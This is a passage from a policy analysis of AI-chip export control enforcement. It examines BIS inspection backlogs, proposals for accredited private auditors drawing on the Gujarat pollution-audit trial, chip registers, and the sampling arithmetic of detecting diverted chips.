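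Applied Materials had strong reasons to prefer a reading of the law that allowed the sales. BIS had not decided on its applications for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts, and SMIC was considering foreign suppliers. Losing the implanter sales would have cost the company $112 million to $150 million in annual revenue, and it estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year.

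Even a fine of twice the value of a sale may be less than the value of keeping the customer. Applied Materials' penalty of $252.5 million was the legal maximum and, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, the second-highest in BIS history. But it was only about a quarter of what the company expected to lose each year without SMIC.

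The penalty came in February 2026, almost five years after the first illegal shipment and three and a half years after the last attempt. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the Justice Department was investigating the shipments, so officials knew of them within 32 months of the first and perhaps much sooner. All 54 shipments had gone through by then. SMIC had told Applied Materials that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its plants, so the equipment probably helped it increase production while the case went on.

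BIS might have noticed earlier by comparing information it already had. Applied Materials had told BIS in its license applications that SMIC wanted the implanters. Applied's Korean subsidiary had mainly refurbished used machines, but in 2021 it began receiving partly built new ones from Massachusetts. Neither fact proved a violation, but together they gave BIS reason to ask where the machines were going next.

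To prevent a repeat, the settlement requires Applied Materials to complete two internal audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027. If the company fails to pay the settlement or complete the audits, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can take away its export privileges for three years. BIS says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left. Freifeld and Ward report that the Justice Department and the securities regulator have closed their related inquiries and will take no further action against the company.

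A smaller settlement a month earlier involved a transfer within China. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that a European company paid $1.5 million because its subsidiary there had transferred chipmaking items to a plant on the Entity List.

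## Government inspectors and accredited private auditors

Checking whether chips are still in the building where the seller delivered them usually requires a visit. BIS officers make only about 1,500 end-use checks a year, across all controlled goods and all countries. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald's March 2026 proposal for private inspections. That region includes four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026. Aarne and Grunewald think BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

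More money would help. CNAS (2025) estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. According to *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026), the Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified about the budget to a House committee on July 14. In September, Avellar and Grunewald still treated the money as uncertain and doubted it would close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources.

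### The checks that nobody finished

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. A pre-license check looks at whether the buyer is genuine before a sale, and a *post-shipment verification* looks at whether the buyer has the goods and is using them as declared. For post-shipment verifications, a BIS specialist picks risky shipments from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. An export control officer visits the user, and the specialist rates the result as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" covers cases where the officer could not find the user or get into the building. An unfavorable result should lead to an investigation, and an unfavorable or unverified result should put the company on a watch list that BIS consults when reviewing later license applications.

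The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. The United States sent about 9.3 million exports there in those five years, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600. That ratio understates the coverage, because the 9.3 million include ordinary goods that BIS had no reason to inspect.

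More seriously, the auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS did select were still open in its case system, some after several years. In 23 of these, nobody had made the visit. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, less than the chips in nine H100 servers. BIS had the inspector general remove the descriptions of the goods from the public version.

In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for these steps after a favorable visit and five after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 of them, BIS had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. A company could therefore fail an inspection and then apply for more American goods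 without extra scrutiny.

BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to open each record to find them. BIS plans to replace the system instead of adding alerts. It agreed to monitor open checks routinely and report on them to the assistant secretary for enforcement. But it rejected the wording of the finding that it had not taken "adequate action", arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it blamed weaknesses left by the previous administration.

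BIS is right that an audit of end-use checks doesn't measure its criminal investigations. But in May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* found that BIS also needed to strengthen its end-use checks to stop restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus. As with the China checks, supervisors had not consistently made staff follow up on possible violations.

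These audits matter for proposals to use private inspectors because hiring more people to visit data centers would do little good if their reports went into the same queue.

### What an inspector has to do

Avellar and Grunewald propose that, before an inspection, the data center's operator send the inspector the serial numbers of the hardware that should be in the building, a map of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. On site, the inspector would check a random sample of serial numbers against the list, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and record any discrepancies in a report to BIS.

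The Super Micro case shows why some of the other precautions are recommended. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection, so inspectors should check the identity of everyone who meets them. The case also involved replica servers, so inspectors should test whether the equipment works and look for labels that someone has moved. The strongest test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the secret key built into it, though this takes longer than reading a label.

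Inspectors can save the cost of travel by using video. They can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building, asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high" for effectiveness and both kinds of video inspection "medium". They worry mainly that an operator could use AI to generate a false video feed in real time. Unpredictable instructions make this harder, and so would a second kind of sensor, such as the laser scanners that nuclear inspectors combine with cameras to detect movement around stored material.

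In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Chip inspectors with a reliable delivery record have one advantage over those nuclear inspectors, because they can detect a shortage without finding the missing chips.

### Buyers that BIS has already vetted

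The nearest existing model for regular inspections is BIS's Validated End-User program. BIS vets a buyer once, and sellers can then ship it specified goods without applying for a license each time. In return, the buyer accepts reporting duties and site visits, and BIS can withdraw the buyer's validated status if it finds a problem. Data centers in the program must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which ordinary chip buyers don't have to do. CSIS found that this approach gives the US government a better view of who is using the chips.

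BIS went further in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned. According to rebuilding.tech, a company could get the national version of the status only if it could verify that its chips had not left the intended country.

The program gives a company that expects to buy more chips a good reason to comply, but the inventory reports come from the buyer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a post about audits of export compliance, makes the same point about end-use certificates. Buyers write these statements about themselves, and a company that plans to divert goods will not admit it. Someone independent has to compare the log with the chips in the racks, and at present that person is a BIS official.

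### The export auditor proposal

Aarne and Grunewald propose that private firms do most of this work. Their scheme has six parts:

1. BIS decides which classes of exports need an auditor, such as AI chips or chipmaking machines.
2. Audit firms apply to BIS for accreditation. The candidates include the large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and new companies set up for the purpose.
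3. Each firm submits an audit plan that explains how it would detect diversion, and BIS approves or rejects it.
4. The importer hires an accredited firm. If a Malaysian cloud company buys 10,000 chips, for example, the cloud company engages the auditor.
5. The auditor monitors the goods according to its plan and tells BIS if it finds evidence of a violation.
6. BIS can penalize an auditor that fails to carry out its plan.

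For AI chips, the auditor would mainly check that the declared user still has the chips in a permitted place. The basic method would be to visit data centers at random, check that the number of servers is about right, and inspect a few closely. Chipmaking machines are so large that smugglers rarely move them across borders, so an auditor would check who is using each machine and what it is making.

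The proposal is goal-based, so auditors must reach a set detection rate but may choose how. Grunewald and Aarne's example of a suitable goal is a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. One firm might do this with frequent visits, while another might use remote checks and visit only when the results look odd. A firm that found a cheaper reliable method could charge less, as in the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield proposed.

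The penalty, however, depends on the plan. An auditor that carries out an approved plan and still misses a diversion would apparently have done its duty. That is fair to the auditor, since a 95 percent detection rate means that one diverted chip in twenty goes undetected even when everyone does the job properly. But BIS must then be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and check whether the auditor is following the approved one.

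BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of particular licenses, or it could create a license exception that lets an export go ahead without the usual license if the buyer hires an auditor. Exporters would probably prefer the exception. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, more than half of the respondents said they had lost business because of licensing delays, though the true share could be lower because exporters with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A Malaysian data center that has needed a license since November might gladly pay for inspections if it could then get its servers without waiting.

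The same survey raises doubts about whether BIS could run the program. Respondents said the agency had become so opaque and unresponsive that some had hired law firms to find out things it used to tell applicants routinely. BIS had also lost track of 99 inspections. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three full-time BIS staff could start the program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They point out that BIS already does similar work for Validated End-Users.

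### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has used a system with the same basic structure since 1996. Factories with a high potential for pollution have to hire a certified private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

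In practice the audits were unreliable, and everyone involved knew it. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator's help. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched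 the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially bad for particulates from boilers, where auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the standard but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

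The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from honest firms joining the trial. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. That figure is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

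Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The researchers also argue that the changes support each other. For example, an auditor who fears an unannounced re-check may still prefer to please the client if the client decides whom to hire next year.

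One difference between Gujarat and chips may be that the regulator in Gujarat punished offenders. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the trial, so a truthful report could seriously harm a plant. If BIS leaves reports of missing chips unread, operators have little reason to change their behavior when auditors become more honest.

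Violations were also very common in Gujarat, so repeat visits often exposed a dishonest auditor. Suppose instead that two data centers out of 100 have missing chips, and that BIS re-checks 20 of the 100 at random. There is a 64 percent chance that it misses both, so an auditor that reported every chip present without visiting any of the data centers would usually go undetected.

BIS could solve this problem by creating discrepancies for auditors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. BIS could add servers that a data center never received to the list it gives the auditor. An honest auditor would report them as missing, and one that hadn't looked would probably report them as present. A firm that detects 95 percent of missing servers should find about 19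 out of 20 false entries, and would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding 16 or fewer. These tests would cost BIS almost nothing. They would show whether the auditor looks, but not whether it can recognize a good replica, so BIS would still need some physical re-checks.

### Random visits and informed ones

More inspections do not guarantee better compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants in Gujarat, assigning the extra visits at random. The study covered 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly better, and the researchers thought this was because the inspections were poorly targeted.

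When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This is a reason to be cautious about spending a larger BIS budget on random checks, and about the random inspections that Aarne and Grunewald treat as the basic method.

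For chips, random selection has the different advantage that a smuggler can't avoid it by looking respectable. Megaspeed had real data centers and a plausible business. A sensible plan might choose some sites at random from the full list and direct the remaining visits to sites with unexplained shortages, new owners or too little power for their chips. Inside each building, the auditor should always pick the servers at random, or the operator may steer the visit toward the working ones.

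Targeting also depends on good information. Even in Gujarat, the researchers judged that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. BIS would have to give auditors its delivery records and watch list, which was missing names.

Customs offices have also used private inspectors. Under pre-shipment inspection, a private firm examines imports before they leave the exporting country. *Tariff evasion and customs corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) studies whether this reduces tariff evasion and the corruption among customs officers that allows it. Dean Yang used a customs reform in the Philippines to study the risk that closing off one kind of crime shifts it elsewhere. An export auditor program could have the same effect. If BIS exempted small orders, smugglers could split their purchases among shell companies, as they could have under the AI Diffusion Rule. Like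 the laboratory tests for chips bound for China, inspection before shipment also comes too early to catch goods that smugglers divert after delivery.

### Who should pay, choose and re-check

In Aarne and Grunewald's version, the company under inspection chooses its auditor, as companies did in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. BIS's accreditation and oversight would reduce the danger, but Gujarat also certified its auditors and could revoke their certification. The safer design in the last column draws on the lessons of the trial and the false entries described above.

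| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Export auditor proposal | A safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The importer, from accredited firms | BIS, at random from accredited firms |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The importer | A fund that collects a fee on each chip |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, very little | Independent colleges | BIS | BIS, with re-checks and false entries |
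| What the auditor earns | Whatever the plant agrees to | A flat fee, later linked to accuracy | A market price | A set fee linked to accuracy |

The fund would be easy to finance. Aarne and Grunewald put the cost of monitoring a million AI chips at about $2.5 million a year, so even a one-time fee of $10 on each $25,000 chip would cover about four years of monitoring. BIS might need permission from Congress to collect such a fee itself, but it could perhaps avoid this by making payment into an independent fund a condition of the license.

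A drawback of random assignment is that auditors would no longer compete for clients on price, and the hope of cheaper methods was a main attraction of the proposal. BIS could keep some of that competition by assigning more work to firms that find more of the false entries or achieve the same detection rate for less money. Firms would then compete to satisfy BIS, whereas under the original proposal they would have to satisfy the importer first.

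Re-checks would take up much of BIS's time. If auditors made 1,000 visits a year and BIS repeated 20 percent of them, it would have to make 200 more inspections, equal to about 13 percent of its present worldwide total. Four officers, most of the smallest team that Aarne and Grunewald think could run the program, would each have to make about one visit a week, mostly abroad. BIS could hire a separate group of inspectors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, provided that those inspectors never competed with the auditors for the same work.

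A chip designer can recognize its own products, which would help in an audit, but it has reasons not to find violations. If Nvidia's auditors discovered that a customer was diverting chips, Nvidia would lose the customer and acquire "knowledge" that could make it liable for further sales. The clothing industry offers some support for using a company's own staff as auditors. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways in which a global clothing brand found auditors for its suppliers, and the brand's own employees did better audits and recorded more violations. But a clothing brand pays for audits largely to protect itself from scandals at its suppliers, so its incentives differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia's staff could help an independent auditor identify suspicious equipment without being responsible for the report.

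### Bribes

An operator that has diverted chips could bribe the auditor to report that they are still there. As with the fines discussed earlier, deterrence requires that the auditor stand to lose more than the bribe divided by the chance that BIS discovers the false report. Suppose an operator has sold 1,000 H100s worth $25 million and offers $1 million for a clean report. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the auditor would need to have more than $5 million at stake.

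Losing its accreditation might not cost a specialist firm much. If five firms shared the monitoring of five million chips, each would take in about $2.5 million a year at Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, and only part of that would be profit. The low cost of auditing makes the program attractive but leaves each auditor with little future income to protect. BIS could require each firm to post a bond of several million dollars, or favor large inspection companies with valuable reputations in other industries.

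A bond wouldn't stop an employee from taking a bribe without the company's knowledge. BIS could require that two inspectors from different offices, chosen shortly beforehand, make each visit, and that the firm keep its photographs so a later inspector can compare them with the racks. The operator would then have to bribe more people, and any one of them could report the others for a reward.

### Getting into the building

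Neither BIS nor a private firm has a right to enter a foreign data center, so the buyer would have to agree to inspections before it gets the chips. The agreement should allow visits at a few hours' notice. In the Gujarat trial, auditors under both sets of rules arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to run their pollution controls for the day. Chip smugglers have allegedly used advance notice to set out replicas.

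Even if the buyer consents, the host government may object to a private firm collecting evidence for American prosecutors. An inspection company with a local office might cause less friction than an American official, because such companies already inspect factories and cargo around the world. But local secrecy laws could prevent it from sending records abroad. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through foreign companies without formal agreements between governments. When American agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore in 2025, Singaporean officers took part. An agreement for local officers to take part regularly would make the auditor's findings more useful, because local police could act on them if the operator had also lied to its suppliers or to customs.

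Data center operators will also worry about their secrets. An auditor needs to see serial numbers, racks and inventory records, but not customers' data or models. Still, the number and type of chips in a building can reveal a company's plans to its competitors. BIS could limit this risk by letting the auditor keep the detailed inventory and send BIS only the totals and any discrepancies. But BIS would then have to ask for the inventory before each re-check, which might warn a dishonest auditor. BIS could avoid this by having every audit firm deposit its records in encrypted form at the time of the visit.

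An auditor that reports a client may put that client out of business and lose its fees. Random assignment removes most of this problem, because the auditor gets its next job from BIS. But a large accounting firm might also sell tax advice or consulting to the same company, and that work could be worth far more than the inspections. BIS already bars the laboratories that test chips bound for China from having a financial stake in any party to the sale. It could apply a similar rule to export auditors and their parent companies. It should also pay auditors for accuracy, as Gujarat did, and not for each violation they report, which would encourage them to treat a server that is away for repair as a smuggled one.

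## Counting chips: registers, random samples and the chance of detection

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips because it reportedly imported about 50,000 more processors than Nvidia found at its sites. Inspectors can make the same comparison at any data center if they know how many chips should be there and can count how many are.

AI chips are unusually easy to count. Inspectors can measure the uranium powder and gas in nuclear plants only approximately, but they can count chips exactly. Each chip has a serial number, and its price of around $25,000 gives an honest owner reason to keep track of it. Chips are most useful in large groups with plenty of power and cooling, so operators install most of them in big data centers, where an inspector can cover thousands in one visit.

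### A register of where chips should be

Finding out how many chips should be in a building is harder than counting them. According to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a primary problem for enforcement was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. This is still largely true. Sellers often know only their first buyers, export filings record past shipments, and few data centers have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald point out that private auditors would start with even less information, because export filings are confidential and BIS would need a secure way to share them.

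Two newer sources fill part of the gap. Under the November 2026 rule, a company that ships chips without a license to an American-owned buyer in one of the five newly restricted countries must report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The tool covers just over 100,000 data center chips so far, at most about a tenth of the million controlled chips that CNAS estimated were already outside the United States in 2023.

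CNAS proposed that BIS build a central register of exported AI chips. BIS would require a license for these exports, which it would normally grant in return for the data the register needs. Owners would then report any chips they resold, destroyed or lost. BIS already has a similar reporting requirement for some high-performance computers. CNAS thought a pilot could cost less than $1 million.

Suppose a data center in Johor receives 10,000 chips in January, sells 200 to a university in April and scraps 30 broken ones. The register should then list 9,770 chips in Johor. If the data center never reported the sale and the breakages, an inspector in May would find 230 chips missing and start a pointless investigation.

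A register can also settle who is to blame for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "chain of custody" in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if someone diverts the chip. This gives every seller a reason to record its sales promptly. But a smuggler could record a sale to a shell company, which would become the responsible holder and then disappear. BIS could keep the seller responsible until the buyer had confirmed delivery and passed a check.

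A register of exports would also miss chips that smugglers obtain through an American company, as in Operation Gatekeeper. A register that began at the packaging plant would include them, though BIS would probably need new legal authority to track chips that never leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate in recording resales abroad.

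### How many chips to check

Once BIS had a register, it could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. CNAS calculated how many it would need to check:

*number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)*

Here *S* is the number of chips in the register, *N* is the smallest number of missing chips that BIS wants to detect, and *p* is the chance of finding at least one of them. CNAS set *S* at one million, *N* at 10,000 and *p* at 90 percent. Each random check then has a 1 percent chance of finding a missing chip, and 229 checks are enough to reach 90 percent. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

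The number of checks rises steeply if BIS wants to notice smaller losses from the same million chips:

| Missing chips | Checks every six months for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 229 |
| 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 100 | about 23,000 |

Random checks are therefore much better at protecting the American lead in total computing power than at keeping chips out of a weapons laboratory. According to CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), training a leading general-purpose model cost-effectively then took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but a specialized model for a task such as predicting protein sequences needed only tens to hundreds. CNAS called stopping such small quantities "a highly difficult problem for enforcement".

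The formula also assumes that the register is accurate. If honest owners had failed to update the records for 1 percent of their chips, 229 checks would turn up two or three discrepancies even with no smuggling. That is as many as BIS would expect from the loss of 10,000 chips. BIS would have to investigate each discrepancy before drawing any conclusion, and it could manage three investigations but not 300.

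In 2023 nobody knew whether large-scale smuggling was happening. CNAS's best guess was that hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. Since then, court cases and Epoch AI's estimates have made a worldwide test for smuggling less useful, and BIS now mainly needs to know which companies have missing chips. Testing companies one by one takes many more checks, because the sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number. BIS would need 229 checks to notice a 1 percent loss from a million chips worldwide, and nearly as many to notice a 1 percent loss at a single company with 20,000. For 200 companies, BIS would need about 46,000 checks every six months.

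### Seventy visits a month

An inspector who visits a data center can cover all its chips in one trip. Aarne and Grunewald's proposal for accredited private auditors depends on such visits. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would cost $2.5 million a year and give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months.

A simplified calculation shows what this estimate requires. Suppose every chip's site has the same probability *p* of a visit in any month, regardless of when the last visit was. The chance of no visit in six months is (1 − *p*)⁶, so the inspectors need:

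*1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.95*

This gives a *p* of about 39 percent. In an average month, inspectors would have to visit buildings that together hold about 393,000 of the million chips. At 70 visits a month, each visit would have to cover about 5,600 chips on average. That is 840 visits a year, so each can cost about $3,000.

Both figures look optimistic. A site with 5,600 H100s has 700 servers and draws about 8 megawatts, which is common for a large cloud company but not for a university or a small operator. If the average visit covered only 500 chips, the inspectors would need to make about 790 visits a month, and the cost would rise to $28 million a year.

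The $3,000 has to pay for travel, the inspection and the report. CNAS assumed that a government employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, or about $1,200 per working day. At that rate, $3,000 would pay for two and a half days of one inspector's time, with nothing left for travel. Aarne and Grunewald treat their figure as an upper bound because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods, but a thorough visit by two people could easily cost $10,000.

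Even so, paying for the program would probably be easier than finding the inspectors and getting them into the buildings. At $10,000 a visit, the program would cost $8.4 million a year, or $8.40 per chip. If small sites raised the cost to $28 million, that would still be only about 0.1 percent of the chips' price. The 840 visits, however, equal more than half of all the end-use checks BIS now makes worldwide, for every kind of controlled goods.

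The calculation also assumes that a visit always reveals a diversion. If inspectors noticed only half of the diversions at the sites they visited, the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95 to 73 percent, and they would have to make 140 visits a month to bring it back to 95 percent.

Smugglers may need much less than six months to move chips. The largest known batch of Super Micro servers allegedly left for China within a few weeks. At the proposed rate, the chance of a visit is 39 percent in the first month and 78 percent within three. Raising the chance to 95 percent within one month would take about 170 visits a month, which would cost $6 million a year at $3,000 each. That seems worth the money, because early discovery could stop the next delivery.

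Aarne and Grunewald's estimate depends on visiting larger sites more often, which makes the average less reassuring. The following invented example has a million chips at 525 sites and the same 70 visits a month:

| Number of sites | Chips at each | Visits a month to the whole group | Chance of a visit to a given site within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 115 | 4,000 | 57.5 | 98% |
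| 400 | 100 | 2.5 | 4% |

The chance is still 95 percent for a chip chosen at random, but smugglers don't choose chips at random. The 400 small sites hold 40,000 chips, four times the loss CNAS wanted to be able to notice, and inspectors would almost never visit any particular one. Inspectors would need to make another 155 visits a month to give the small sites the same 39 percent monthly chance as in the simple calculation.

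Inspectors could also visit every site in turn. At 5,600 chips per visit and 70 visits a month, they would cover all one million chips in about two and a half months. However, an operator that had just been inspected would know that it wouldn't be inspected again for a while. If visits were random, inspectors might return the following week.

### How many servers to test

Nobody wants to test 700 servers one at a time. If a share *f* of the servers is fake, the chance of finding at least one fake in *n* random checks is:

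*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

| Share of servers that are fake | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

At five minutes per check, 29 checks take about two and a half hours and 299 take about 25 hours. The formula overestimates the number of checks needed at smaller sites because it assumes an inspector could test the same server twice. In a building with 700 servers, seven of them fake, about 240 checks would be enough, rather than 299.

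Seven fake servers would stand in for 56 missing chips, worth about $1.4 million. An inspector concerned about large-scale diversion could accept the risk of overlooking that loss and make 29 checks, which are likely to expose an operator that has sold a tenth of its chips. An inspector worried about chips reaching a weapons laboratory would need to make many more checks.

A large sample doesn't help if the inspector can't recognize a fake. If half the servers in a room are replicas like those in the Super Micro case, an inspector who checks five will probably find one, provided each check includes making the server run. But an inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list could read 299 labels, or all of them, and find nothing wrong. If each check detects a replica only half the time and 10 percent of the servers are fake, the inspector needs 59 checks instead of 29, as many as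 if 5 percent were fake and the checks were perfect.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways of checking that chips are where they should be. They rate the effectiveness of each by how hard it would be for three kinds of adversary to evade: a well-funded group with links to a state, a company that buys through shell companies, and a broker set up to supply forbidden customers.

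| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the site | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Fairly invasive, but only during installation | In similar forms |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Fairly invasive | In similar forms |
| Request to return a chip | High | Fairly invasive | No |

A "high" rating means that all three adversaries would find the method difficult to evade, while "medium" means that a sophisticated one could evade it. Like the same researchers' ratings of customer screening, these are based on judgment, not tests.

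In an *on-site visit*, an inspector checks a random sample of machines against the operator's inventory. The "high" rating seems fair only if the inspector also tests whether the machines work. The Super Micro case suggests that a broker with enough replicas and labels could pass an inspection without that test.

Each fixed camera should hold a digital certificate that proves which device recorded the pictures. It should also be in view of another camera, which would record anyone who covered or moved it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the tamper-resistant cameras that nuclear inspectors use, but no company sells these commercially. They found a promising security camera on the open market but couldn't confirm that it adds the time and place to its pictures. Cameras can show that nobody has removed a rack since the last visit, but they are less useful for establishing that the rack contained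 real chips to begin with.

A *directed video walkthrough*, in which an employee carries the camera, suits buildings where fixed cameras are impractical and sites where another check has raised suspicion. Afterwards, the auditor compares the number of racks, the serial numbers and the layout with the operator's records. Because the employee handles everything, the auditor can't pull on a cable or feel whether a machine is warm. But an auditor could do several walkthroughs in the time it takes to fly to one site, and might use them to decide which sites to visit in person.

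In a *return request*, BIS picks a serial number from the register and tells the owner to send in that chip. The owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it through an established carrier to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check its identity, look for signs of tampering and send it back. A missing or late chip leads to an investigation.

The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the right country. By itself, this is weak evidence in Southeast Asia, because a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes only about four hours. The carrier's receipt matters more, and in CNAS's version of the scheme, staff check where the package came from. Staff would also need to recognize a replica, or a different chip with the requested serial number attached.

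Removing chips for inspection would occasionally interrupt work at a data center. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5 percent of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, owners would already replace 100 of every 2,000 chips, and sending in one more for inspection would be a trivial addition. Newer evidence suggests that the chips are more reliable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center. The center replaced only about 0.45 percent a year, or nine in 2,000, but even then one more would be a small burden. In Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems, however, several processors share a liquid-cooled tray, and an owner might have to send the whole tray.

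Each return request would add about $200 in shipping and staff time. Most of the cost of CNAS's design is fixed, because it includes 33 employees, 30 of them in offices around the world, and a reserve of 100 chips to lend to owners. The total would be about $10.9 million a year for 500 requests (nearly $22,000 each) and $11.8 million for 5,000 (about $2,400 each). CNAS says the system could handle 30,000 requests a year, which by its figures would cost about $17 million. A pilot with staff in only a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, would avoid much of the fixed cost.

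BIS could use return requests to test the register as a whole and site visits to test particular operators. To detect a 1 percent loss at one site, it might need to check more than 200 chips. An inspector can check that many on site in a few days, but an operator with 5,600 chips would rightly object to mailing in 4 percent of them.

### What a correct count can miss

Copied serial numbers are a problem for every method that relies on labels. A register would expose a copy if the same number were reported from two buildings at once, but it would miss a replica in Malaysia whose original is in China, since nobody in China reports to the register. The inspector therefore has to establish that the labelled object is a working chip, and the best evidence is a signed reply from the chip itself.

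Chips can also disappear before anyone installs them. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers and sent them on to China. An inspector who visited the declared data center a month later might have been told that the servers were still in a warehouse, which is often true of legitimate deliveries. BIS could require the buyer to confirm each delivery within a few days, give the warehouse's address and install the chips by a set deadline. Inspectors could compare the confirmation with the carrier's records. For a large order, they should also visit the warehouse.

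Small sites are hard to cover, as the example of 525 sites showed, but a large scheme that used many of them would still risk detection. If a smuggler removed the chips from 100 sites that held 100 each, and each site had a 4 percent chance of a visit within six months, inspectors would have about a 98 percent chance of visiting at least one. However, they would probably visit only about four, and if each site had a different owner on paper, they might not connect those with the other 96. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remained a small part of the market. That would spare many universities and small companies but, like other exemptions for small orders, would encourage smugglers to split their purchases.

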